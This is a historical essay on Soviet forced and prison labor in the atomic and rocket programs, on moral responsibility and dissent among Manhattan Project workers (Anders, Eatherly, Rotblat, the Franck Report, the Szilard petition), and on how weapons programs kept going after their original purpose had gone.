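Kurchatov asked for 200 tonnes of uranium metal when he had 700 grams of powder. By the end of 1943, Groves controlled two of the three known sources, in the Belgian Congo and Canada, according to the Historical Association's *Czech uranium*. The Soviet government began mining in Tajikistan that year and planned to send 450 students to help during their holidays. Donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths, 75 to 100 kilograms at a time. Hardly anyone volunteered, and the whole industry employed 500 people at the end of 1944.

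In December 1944, Stalin gave the mines to the secret police, who picked prisoners with experience in mining or chemistry from other camps. By August 1945, 2,295 of them were at work. Five years later, the Central Asian mines and plants had 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners. Several thousand others were exiles, mostly Crimean Tatars and Moldovans whom the police had deported. The Moldovans gained the right to return in 1948, but the authorities kept them because they might talk about the mines.

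Ore output rose from about 10,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 600,000 in 1950. The number of prisoners only tripled over roughly the same period, so much of the increase must have come from better equipment, more mines and other workers.

The Soviet Union also took over mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia and across the border in Saxony, where the Soviet company Wismut ran them. At the start of 1953, these mines still supplied almost half of the uranium for the newer reactors. Medvedev says German prisoners of war, nearly 50,000 of them in 1948, and interned German civilians did most of the work. This is doubtful for Saxony, where most miners were local civilians. Labor offices conscripted many of them in the first years, and Wismut later attracted others with high pay and extra rations. At Jáchymov, the Czechoslovak government replaced the Germans partly with its own political prisoners.

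### The camps behind the closed cities

Atomic plants needed more skilled builders than the mines did. Many of the prisoners and soldiers who built the plants had learned their trades as forced laborers in Germany, and the Soviet authorities suspected them of disloyalty because they had been there. Medvedev collected these figures from camp archives and histories of the sites.

| Site | Purpose | Prisoners | Date |
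|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asian mines and plants | Uranium ore | 7,210 | 1950 |
| Chelyabinsk-40 (Mayak and Ozersk) | Plutonium | 20,376 | End of 1947 |
| Arzamas-16 | Bomb design and assembly | More than 10,000 | End of 1947 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Uranium-235 | More than 18,000 | 1950–51 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Underground plutonium plant | 27,314 | January 1953 |

Soldiers worked alongside the prisoners, and at Chelyabinsk-40 the two groups together numbered 45,000 in 1948. Anatoly Osipov, one of the soldiers, recalled that officers sorted the former prisoners of war by who had liberated them, giving the worst barracks, food and clothing to men freed by the Americans and the next worst to those freed by the British. He said that only convicts with sentences of 10 to 15 years worked on the plant's 151-meter chimney, which swayed in the wind, and that men fell to their deaths from it every day.

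In January 1949, corroded tubes forced Mayak's first reactor to shut down. The safe solution was to drop the uranium blocks into the pool underneath, but this could have damaged many of them, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium to replace them. Beria, Vannikov, Vannikov's deputy and Kurchatov decided to have people take the blocks out from above. Over 39 days, the male staff and thousands of prisoners removed 39,000 intensely radioactive blocks and checked each one by eye. Kurchatov sorted some of them himself and received a dangerous dose. Medvedev is sure that this work had more victims than the Chernobyl cleanup, but nobody can verify this because the prisoners had no dosimeters.

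Prisoners who finished their sentences often remained captive. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, in The Moscow Times, includes an account of the problem at Arzamas-16 by Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After about fifty prisoners escaped from the camp there and troops hunted them down, the authorities replaced men serving long sentences with men serving short ones, who had more to lose by running away. But these men soon completed their terms and knew where the laboratory was, so the authorities sent them into permanent exile in Magadan, on the Pacific coast. By January 1952, more than 10,000 former prisoners and construction soldiers from secret sites were working under guard in the Magadan region. The government began releasing them in 1954, after Stalin's death.

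### How many people

Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 people for the entire Soviet bomb project but gives no source for them. His figure for the Manhattan Project is similar, at 610,000 hires, but the two may not measure the same thing. The American figure counts everyone the contractors hired over several years and leaves out the miners in the Belgian Congo. The Soviet figure could be a cumulative total or the workforce at one time, and it may include miners abroad.

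In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites a 1950 CIA estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project. More than three-quarters of them were miners, most of them in Eastern Europe. If that estimate is roughly right, a total of 600,000 over the whole project is plausible and may be low.

Some claims are much higher. In his 1990s Moscow Times article, Medvedev said the project had used "millions of prisoners". Rodkin (2008), in *The Soviet Atomic Project in the Memoirs of Participants*, reports that some historians think up to 20 million people worked for the atomic industry. That would have been about one in nine Soviet citizens, so the figure could only make sense if it covered several decades and included many indirect suppliers.

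The camp figures do not support "millions" either. The five figures in the table add up to about 83,000, although they come from different years and omit several sites. Many more people must have passed through the camps than lived there at any one time, but their number would have to be more than twenty times the table's total to reach two million. Medvedev's later article, which relies more on archives, does not repeat the claim.

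### How a sharashka worked

The secret police did not arrest engineers to staff laboratories, at least in the cases of Korolev and Tupolev. Korolev worked at a Moscow rocket institute whose patron, Marshal Tukhachevsky, fell victim to Stalin's purge of the army in 1937. The police then arrested the institute's director and his deputy, Georgy Langemak, who had worked on the rockets later used in the Katyusha launcher. Under torture, Langemak named a colleague, the engine designer Valentin Glushko. The police shot Langemak and the director in January 1938, then arrested Glushko in March and Korolev in June. The charges against Korolev included destroying an experimental rocket plane, which was undamaged in the institute's hangar.

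Korolev confessed after a beating and received a ten-year sentence. He spent several months of 1939 at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far northeast, where he lost half his teeth to scurvy. Of the about 600 people in his camp when he arrived, only 200 were alive when he left. His mother and two famous pilots had petitioned for a new hearing, and Beria, who had just taken over the secret police, agreed to one. It ended with a new eight-year sentence.

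Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer and Korolev's former teacher, had been a prisoner since October 1937. Stalin had him list specialists who could help the aircraft industry. One prisoner remembered 25 names on the list, and another remembered 200. Korolev was on it, so in September 1940 the police moved him from an ordinary prison to Tupolev's prison bureau.

Conditions at the bureau were far better than in the Kolyma camps. According to a HistoryNet review of a memoir by Tupolev's deputy, Leonid Kerber, inmates were neither starved nor physically tortured, but they worked under constant threat of reprisal. Guards watched the barracks, and Beria passed on Stalin's specifications for new aircraft. Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber, which first flew in January 1941. The review also credits Tupolev with the Pe-2, but another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led that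 design.

Prisoners whose work succeeded could win their freedom. The authorities released Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941, and Petlyakov received a Stalin Prize. Korolev was still a prisoner in 1942, when the police moved him to a sharashka in Kazan where Glushko was developing rocket engines to help propeller aircraft take off. The government freed Korolev and Glushko in July 1944 with more than thirty other engineers, but it did not overturn their convictions. A court cleared Korolev only in 1957, a few months before Sputnik.

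In prison, Korolev worked on a bomber and on rocket boosters for aircraft. When he proposed two long-range missiles in October 1944, a few months after his release, the aviation industry showed little interest. A large organization of free employees built the R-7 and the rockets that put Sputnik and Gagarin into orbit more than a decade later. Tupolev also made his most important contribution to the nuclear program after prison. His Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a 1951 test.

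The sharashkas therefore do not deserve credit for Soviet spaceflight. They probably saved Korolev's life and kept him working with engines, but the police who ran them had also sent him to the camp where his life was in danger.

### The geneticist at Sungul

Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a Russian geneticist, had worked in Berlin since 1925 and in 1937 refused an order to return to the Soviet Union. Soviet police arrested him in Berlin after the war and sent him to a labor camp in Kazakhstan, where he nearly starved. In 1947 officials tracked him down because the atomic project needed research on how radiation affects living things.

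They took him to Laboratory B at Sungul, in the Urals, not far from Mayak. Encyclopedia's *Laboratory B in Sungul’* (2022) describes it as a sharashka with two divisions, one for radiochemistry and one for radiation biology, which Timofeev-Resovsky headed. From 1948, followers of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko drove genetics out of Soviet universities, but a convicted geneticist could continue parts of it in a secret prison laboratory. When the Nobel authorities asked in 1950 whether he was still alive, Soviet officials did not reply, according to Nuremberg.media's *Testimony on Soviet Scientist Timofeev Ressovskys Work in the Reich* (2021). The government released him in 1951 and cleared his record in 1955, and he later headed a department at a medical institute in Obninsk.

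### The German specialists

Sungul also housed Germans, including Timofeev-Resovsky's old Berlin colleague Karl Zimmer. The Max Delbrück Center's *Karl Günther Zimmer* says the Soviet authorities forced him to work in their nuclear program from 1945 to 1955. According to the National Security Archive, some other Germans volunteered for political reasons or because they were hungry, some were prisoners of war, and special teams deported many others from Germany. Even the volunteers had not expected to stay for more than a few years. Most went home only in 1954 or 1955, after a "cooling off" period in routine factory jobs that let their knowledge go out of date.

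Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who directed science at Sungul for two years, had earlier shown staff at a Soviet factory how to make pure uranium metal. The government rewarded him with a high state decoration, money and a country house, but did not let him leave. Germans also helped develop the gas centrifuge, which became the main Soviet method of separating uranium-235. But the uranium that Soviet teams had found in Germany and the ore from Saxony and Jáchymov were probably needed more urgently than any German's advice, because they made up most of the first load at Mayak.

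The rocket specialists mattered for a shorter time. In October 1946, Soviet forces moved more than 2,000 German specialists east in one operation, and a group of rocket engineers went to an island northwest of Moscow. Soviet engineers asked them for designs but kept them out of the most important Soviet work, and most had left by 1953. Siddiqi (2008) reports in *Soviet rocket man was known in West* that the CIA learned from them that Korolev was a talented chief designer as of 1951, but did not know what he had done since.

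Both superpowers had learned from the V-2, a German missile that prisoners built. After British bombers hit the rocket center at Peenemünde in August 1943, the SS brought prisoners to tunnels in the Harz mountains to dig out an underground factory and then work in it. For the first months, many slept in the tunnels. About 60,000 people passed through the camp, called Mittelbau-Dora, and its subcamps. Roughly 20,000 died, probably more than the V-2 killed as a weapon. Guards hanged prisoners suspected of sabotage from a crane above the assembly line. Wernher von Braun, the V-2's technical director, who later worked on the Saturn V, visited the factory and knew that prisoners worked there. In 1945 the American army shipped parts for about a hundred V-2s out of the area before the Soviet army took over. Soviet engineers, including Korolev, then studied what was left, and Korolev's first ballistic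 missile was a copy of the V-2.

### Did coercion help?

Medvedev gives the Gulag the main credit for the speed of the Soviet project. In *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, the historian Oleg Khlevniuk explains that forced labor suited big construction and mining projects in remote places with terrible climates. Officials could send large numbers of people anywhere and use them in any conditions, regardless of casualties. Khlevniuk calls these "advantages", in quotation marks. After a war that had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and destroyed many homes, the government could hardly have offered hundreds of thousands of builders the pay and facilities that DuPont used to keep people at Hanford.

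The United States built its bomb in about three years, though a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left every month. The Soviet Union took four years from the creation of Beria's committee to its first test, even with the help of spies. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the United States was rich and the Soviet Union was in ruins. But forced labor did not create more workers. A bricklayer at Mayak could not also rebuild a factory in Ukraine, and Stalin could have given the project priority over other employers without imprisoning anyone.

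Coercion probably saved the most time at the mines in Central Asia, where almost nobody wanted to go, and in the reactor hall in 1949, where managers could order people to take radiation doses that no free worker should have accepted. The bomb test came seven months after the reactor failed. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004) reviews a book by A. K. Kruglov that shows how the hurry damaged the environment and led to neglect of workers' health. Kirkus Reviews quotes Holloway's judgment in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the command system "showed itself able to mobilize resources on a massive scale". That ability reflected the priority given to the project as much as the use of prisoners.

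The balance looks much worse for science. Police arrested more than a hundred physicists in Leningrad alone in 1937 and 1938, according to the New Statesman (2016). They shot Matvei Bronstein, one of the most gifted theorists of his generation, when he was 31. The rocket institute lost its leaders and its best engineer within a year. Nobody can say what these people would have built, but executing specialists and then searching the camps for survivors was an inefficient use of talent.

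The leading atomic physicists, by contrast, received large salaries, cars, country houses and, after the 1949 test, prizes and free schooling for their children. They also had some room to object. In 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria's treatment of scientists and asked to leave the committee. Stalin let him go, and Kapitsa soon lost his institute but was not killed. Holloway also tells a story in which Beria asked Kurchatov whether Soviet physics should reject relativity and quantum mechanics as ideologically unsound. Kurchatov replied that it would then have to reject the bomb too. Stalin supposedly said "we can always shoot them later" when he called off the planned attack on the physicists.

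That threat may have made people work hard, but it also encouraged caution. Soviet physicists had designed a lighter and more powerful bomb, but their first bomb was a copy of the American one because the American design was more certain to work. They didn't test their own design until 1951.

### The Soviet case and Mumford's tests

The Soviet atomic project meets Mumford's test of compulsion far more fully than the American one. Groves could draft some of his young scientists, but he couldn't send them to labor camps like those around Magadan. The Soviet project also meets the test of mass mobilization better, because the rest of society endured much greater deprivation. The government committed large resources to the project during the famine of 1946–47, which killed at least a million people. Central command was also stronger under Stalin.

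Command was weaker in the later space program. Korolev had written from Kolyma that Glushko slandered him. The two worked together for years afterward but fell out again over the N1 Moon rocket. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, describes how they nearly came to blows over its fuel and eventually stopped speaking. Glushko left Korolev to build the rocket without him. American contractors also quarreled, but NASA could make them deliver engines for the same rocket.

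Soviet citizens had no elected legislature that could demand a tour of the plants, as Congressman Engel did at Oak Ridge. The state also hid Korolev's name from them until he died in 1966, although the secrecy was supposed to guard against foreigners. Researchers at the Library of Congress had already worked out who he was in 1964, partly from a book that Soviet censors had approved.

Mumford's idea of replaceable parts fits the camp laborers but not Korolev or Timofeev-Resovsky, whom the state rescued because it could not easily replace them. The government began to dismantle the Gulag economy soon after Stalin's death in 1953, and free workers gradually took over the project's work from prisoners. Krasnoyarsk-26 still used camp labor in the early 1960s, and its last reactor made plutonium until 2010.

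## Moral responsibility when each person does a small part

Very few of the people who built the first atomic bombs objected to them on moral grounds. The prisoners at Mayak could hardly have done so. But builders at Hanford were free to quit, and those who did mostly had personal reasons. Three explanations for the lack of protest are easy to confuse:

- Ignorance: the workers did not know what they were making.
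- Failed imagination: they knew, but could not grasp what it would do.
- Lack of control: they knew and understood, but none of them could have stopped it.

These excuses apply to different people. A pipe fitter who had never heard of plutonium didn't know what he was helping to build, so it makes little sense to ask whether he failed to imagine Hiroshima. General Groves knew as much as anyone and had a great deal of control, so only a failure of imagination could excuse him, if it can excuse anyone.

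### Anders and the Promethean gap

The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) built his account of modern technology around failed imagination. His book *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) describes a "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave humans fire, between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains that Anders thought each human faculty had its own capacity, and that the ability to make things had outgrown the others. People could build a hydrogen bomb but not picture its effects, and they could kill hundreds of thousands but not mourn them.

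Anders suggested a psychological mechanism in "Theses for the Atomic Age", which he wrote for students in Berlin in 1959 and later published in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019). Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is too weak to cause a reaction. He proposed that a stimulus can also be "supraliminal", or too large to cause one. A person can picture a single murder and regret it, but cannot do the same for a hundred thousand, so he concluded that it is far easier to kill a hundred thousand people by pressing a button than to kill one individual.

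Anders thought divided labor made the problem worse. Most workers never see the finished product, and their employers don't expect them to care about it and in the end don't allow them to. The job then seems morally neutral, whatever its purpose. His most extreme example was the staff of the Nazi extermination camps, who believed that they had done "nothing but work". Anders argued that all work is action, so workers are as responsible for it as for anything else they do. He called this condition "mediality", which Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* explains as the placing of technologies and chains of command between people and their actions.

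There is some evidence for the supraliminal. In a survey from the early 1990s, researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. But people can act on a number without feeling how large it is. An engineer can read an estimate of deaths and refuse to build the weapon, even if he can't picture them all.

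Anders also wrote that nobody, whatever their rank, is immune to the gap. A limit that everyone shares might explain why protest was rare, but not why one physicist left Los Alamos while his colleagues stayed. Dawsey, writing as a socialist, makes a related complaint when he asks what happens to the conflict between workers and employers, and who is supposed to resist, if the failure lies in human nature.

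Anders was not quite consistent about blame. In his 1957 "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which Aphelis quotes, he wrote that the people in charge of the bomb do not know what they are doing, and that "neither they nor we can be held responsible" for the gap behind their incompetence. Yet in his 1956 book he insisted that some people are guilty, and that talk of "the suicide of mankind" gives them an excellent alibi. He probably meant that people are not to blame for having limited imaginations, but are to blame for not trying to stretch them. In the "Theses", he told readers to keep trying to picture the effects of what they do, even though they will fail, because the failure should warn them against doing it.

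### The Hiroshima weather pilot

In June 1959 Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former Air Force major who was a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. On August 6, 1945, Eatherly had flown a weather plane over Hiroshima ahead of the bomber. According to Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, he ordered the message saying that conditions made the city a satisfactory target.

The two men's letters appeared in English as *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962). In the first, Anders told Eatherly that technology now lets people take part, "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they cannot imagine and would not approve of if they could. He called this being "guiltlessly guilty". He wrote that Eatherly had left 200,000 dead behind him, and that nobody could repent of so many. (Most estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 are between 70,000 and 140,000.)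 Anders was consoled that Eatherly could not get over what he had done, which he took as proof that a man who had served as a screw could still have a conscience. He contrasted Eatherly with the radar operator on the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb, who had said that to him it was "just a bigger bomb".

In a foreword to the letters, the journalist Robert Jungk describes how, after the war, Eatherly twice attempted suicide, forged a check, and committed robberies in which he took no money. Anders interpreted the crimes as attempts to be punished. In his view, the country refused to treat Eatherly as guilty of the bombing, so Eatherly committed offenses that it did recognize. As the philosopher Christian Bauer summarizes it, the case stood for an age in which a man can become a mass murderer by doing a routine job.

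The journalist William Bradford Huie attacked this account in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). He checked Air Force and Veterans Administration records and found little to admire in Eatherly. Time's *Atom-Age Martyr*, a review of Huie's book, describes a "ban-the-bomb legend" in which Eatherly led the raid. That part of the story is certainly false, but it has lasted. An editor's note in the Spanish edition of the "Theses" says Eatherly dropped the bomb himself.

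Eatherly's troubles may also have had other causes. Jungk mentions that he had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after thirteen months of patrols over the South Pacific. Commentary adds that he received too much radiation while flying into a mushroom cloud at the Bikini tests in 1946, and that his wife had a miscarriage the next year. More recent writers, including Zachary Suri in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (Suri, 2025), still take his remorse seriously. The remorse may well have been real, but Anders made it hard for any evidence to count against his theory, because he took Eatherly's distress as proof of a working conscience and the radar operator's calm as proof of suppression.

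Eatherly is also a doubtful example of failed imagination. Two days before the raid, a Navy captain told the crews that the new bomb would probably knock out almost everything in a three-mile area, so Eatherly had a rough idea of what it would do. He had much less control over what happened. Suri cites an estimate that about 90 people took part in dropping the two bombs. Other weather planes flew to Kokura and Nagasaki that morning. If Eatherly had reported heavy cloud, the bomber would probably have gone to one of those cities, so he could affect which people died but probably not whether a city was bombed.

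Eatherly's first reply to Anders was mostly about authority. He wrote that people would have to rethink their willingness to hand over responsibility for their actions to a party, union, church or state.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result.

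Thompson argued that individuals are responsible to the extent that they helped cause the outcome, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little about what subordinates were doing. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, because that treats a member who fought the policy the same as one who designed it. Saying that someone else would have done the job is not a sufficient excuse; a hired killer, for example, is still guilty even if the client had a second one waiting.

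Suppose a factory makes a poison that will kill 100 people. It needs 1,000 workers to run and employs 1,050, all of whom know what the poison is for. It can't hire anyone else. Each worker can truthfully say that the factory would run without him. If that is a complete excuse, all 1,050 are innocent, even though the factory would have closed if 51 of them had left.

The excuse that production would continue without any one worker also makes blame depend absurdly on staffing. If production needs 1,000 workers and there are exactly 1,000, any one of them could stop it by leaving, so they would all be to blame. If the owner then hired one spare worker, all 1,001 would become innocent.

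Dividing the blame equally isn't much better. Each of the 1,050 would answer for about a tenth of a death, and the owner could halve that share by doubling the workforce. The chief chemist would also be no more to blame than the cleaner. Thompson's approach avoids both problems because each worker answers for what they knowingly contributed, not for a share of a fixed total. The chemist contributed more, so the chemist is more to blame.

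A worker also rarely knows that leaving would make no difference. Suppose he thinks anywhere from 0 to 100 of his colleagues might leave, with each number equally likely. His leaving closes the factory only if exactly 50 others go, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Closing it saves 100 lives, so on average his leaving saves 100 × 1/101, or about one life, which is a good reason to quit.

If a worker is sure that hardly anyone else will quit, the expected benefit of quitting is almost nothing. His best chance of stopping the factory is then to persuade the others, so he has to be able to talk to them. People achieve little by leaving separately, as at Hanford, where DuPont simply replaced the builders who quit.

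### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted to prevent a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

The security chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the dates of some of the reported conversations were impossible, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him in a weak position. The chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was concern for his wife,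 whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. His departure does not seem to have slowed the work. Telling his colleagues why he left might have had more effect, because other scientists had also joined out of fear of Germany, but he was not allowed to.

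Rotblat later gave several reasons why the others stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity. These people wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and planned to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered these people a minority with a social conscience. The majority, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

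That last judgment needs some caution because Rotblat could not discuss the question with his colleagues once he had decided to leave, and he relied on conversations from before then or long after the war. He also knew Los Alamos much better than the other sites. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists in July 1945, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Some of them may have understood that to mean bombing a city, but the scientists polled do not seem indifferent.

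### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work for the bomb, so they had more time to think about politics than those at Los Alamos. On June 2, 1945, Arthur Compton told them what the Interim Committee had been discussing, which set off a flurry of activity, according to the Department of Energy. Seven of them, chaired by James Franck, finished a report nine days later.

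In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. It could still use the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Their main aim was an agreement to control nuclear weapons, either by rationing uranium ore or by tracking every pound of it. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement required.

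The Franck Report of June 1945 argued for delaying use of the bomb even if no international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. It reasoned that using the bomb would start an arms race, and that the United States would benefit from a longer head start if it waited. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.

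Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, who included Compton and Oppenheimer, said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On June 21 the committee reaffirmed its decision to use the bomb. Censors later inked out parts of the report. They removed one sentence and changed "million" to "thousand" where the report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

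Leo Szilard, who had signed the report, then tried to reach the president directly. The first draft of his petition, dated July 3, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. The next day, according to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues.

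Szilard sent copies of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), he told colleagues that they would have less excuse for staying silent than the Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. The physicist Edward Teller received a copy but did not circulate it at Los Alamos, and later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it, from the physicist Eugene Wigner to research assistants, a technician and two soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, who were not free to resign. Of the seven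 members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until August 1, while Truman was still at a conference in Germany. The museum that reprints it as *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) says neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the names, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists don't show what happened to anyone.

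### Why so few objected

Ignorance best explains why most of the Manhattan Project's workforce took part, because compartmentalization kept them from learning that they were helping to make a bomb. The obvious remedy is to tell workers what their work is for. If that would reveal a real military secret, the next best option is to tell outsiders who have their own experts and the power to stop the work.

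A failure of imagination is harder to show among the scientists who did know. Franck's committee wrote that its members lived with a vision of sudden destruction in every major American city, and they calculated how many square miles a bomb could destroy. Anders could fairly have replied that they were picturing their own cities and said much less about the people of Hiroshima or any other Japanese city. His diagnosis implies that designers and officials should have to study a weapon's effects before they build it. He also proposed that people should own and use only things whose effects they could answer for as if they were their own acts. But this would not have helped Szilard, who already understood what the bomb would do and could not get his petition to the president.

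The lack of a channel for dissent better explains why the objections failed than why they were rare. Rotblat could leave but not say why, and the petitioners had to send their petition through the general they were trying to overrule. Franck's report reached Washington, but the committee was free to disregard it. A proper channel would let people who resign explain their reasons to colleagues with the same clearance. It would also protect those who sign a petition and take their objections directly to the decision-maker, who would have to answer them before acting.

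Such a channel might not have saved Hiroshima, since Truman and Stimson could have read everything and still used the bomb. Many scientists also wanted to see whether the bomb worked or believed that it would shorten the war, and none of the three explanations covers these reasons to continue. Still, for the people who knew what they were building, the missing channel seems a more serious problem than a lack of imagination, and one that a government can fix.

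## How weapons programs outlasted their original reasons

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany was not going to have a bomb. Less than eight months later, the project's first bomb used in war destroyed Hiroshima, in Japan. A government can have good reasons to continue a project after the original reason disappears, such as a second enemy that is still fighting. But a project can also continue because of institutional interests and commitments rather than its stated purpose, which might be called capture by momentum. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because the work continues in both.

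### From a German bomb to Japanese cities

German officials decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb, but the Americans did not know that. Wellerstein describes the American bomb as originally a deterrent. As money and labor went into the project, officials came to assume, mostly without discussion, that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one.

No single meeting seems to have shifted the project's focus from Germany to Japan. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to drop the first bomb and favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, partly because the Germans would learn more from a dud than the Japanese would. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration". That November, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near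 a bomb. The target committee considered only Japan when it first met on April 27, 1945, before Germany surrendered.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) called this kind of change "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". An organization that already has a tool looks for a goal that will keep it in use. It may control its own market, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate it, or stimulate the demand that it then meets. When its mission runs out, it may propose another or announce a threat that only it can deal with. Winner's example was the aerospace industry. The country may not need a new bomber, but the companies need the contract, and several cities depend on those companies.

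Winner offered this as a hypothesis about what becomes more common as large systems spread, and did not think it always happens. He also thought many such organizations, each protecting itself, would resist control from the center. If Winner is right, a program may do well on Mumford's test of self-expansion but badly on his test of central command.

The shift to Japan is only a partial example of reverse adaptation. The United States was already at war with Japan when the Army took over the project, and the discussion of Truk came well before the German threat disappeared, so officials didn't invent an enemy to keep the plants running. Better evidence is how little they reconsidered the project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that it had cost nearly $2 billion and that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". He suggested a review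 by scientists with no connection to the project, but Stimson saw no need for one. A bomb that worked and visibly helped to win the war would protect its sponsors from questions about the money. That gave them a motive unrelated to Japan, although it doesn't prove that the motive determined their decisions.

### When it makes sense to finish

Suppose a government thinks a weapon is worth 100 and expects it to cost 80. After spending the 80, it learns that it needs 70 more. It would never have started if it had known the total would be 150, but it should now finish, because it can't recover the first 80. Stopping would leave it with a loss of 80, while spending another 70 to get a weapon worth 100 would reduce the loss to 50.

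This gives sponsors a reason to understate the cost at first. A sponsor who asks for the full 150 gets nothing, but one who asks for 80 and mentions the other 70 only after the 80 is spent gets the weapon, even though the government acts sensibly each time. If the 70 runs out and the project needs another 70, finishing is still the better choice, and the total rises to 220.

The government should disregard the money already spent but treat the overrun as a good reason to distrust the new estimate. The first estimate of 80 should have been 150, so it was too low by a factor of nearly 1.9. If the new estimate of 70 is too low by the same factor, the remaining cost is about 131, and the government should stop.

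The sunk-cost error is different. Suppose the project needs 120 more, so that finishing would now leave a loss of 100, against 80 for stopping. An official who finishes anyway, because stopping would "waste" the first 80, is making a mistake. A contractor with a vested interest can favor finishing without making any mistake, since a 10% profit on the remaining 120 would earn the contractor 12 while taxpayers bear the loss.

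A weapons program can also lose its original purpose. Suppose finishing a weapon would cost another 70, but its value has fallen from 100 to 40 because the enemy has given up. The government should stop unless it finds another use that adds more than 30. Capture is most likely at this point, because the people who propose the new use and estimate its value are often those who would lose their jobs or reputations if the program ended.

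The Manhattan Project does fairly well by this standard, at least in dollars. It had spent roughly $1.3 billion by the end of 1944 and spent about $450 million more by the end of August 1945. The war was costing the United States over $200 million a day, so that additional spending equaled about two days of the war's cost. An official who thought the bomb had a fair chance of shortening the war by a week could justify finishing it without giving any weight to the money already spent. But this calculation leaves out the people in the target cities and the arms race that Franck's committee predicted, and it applies only to the decision to finish the bomb, not the decision to use it.

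Bush's estimate of $400 million also shows that a low estimate can be honest. Nobody had built anything like Oak Ridge, so he could only guess, but his guess affected later decisions much as a deliberate underestimate would have.

### Momentum and the stockpile

Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how a large technical system becomes harder to redirect as money, skills and interests gather around it. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his description of a mass of machines, firms, agencies, schools and professional societies that "have a perceptible rate of growth or velocity". *Momentum*, an essay on the idea, adds that early choices shape an organization's culture, so its members stop exploring alternatives.

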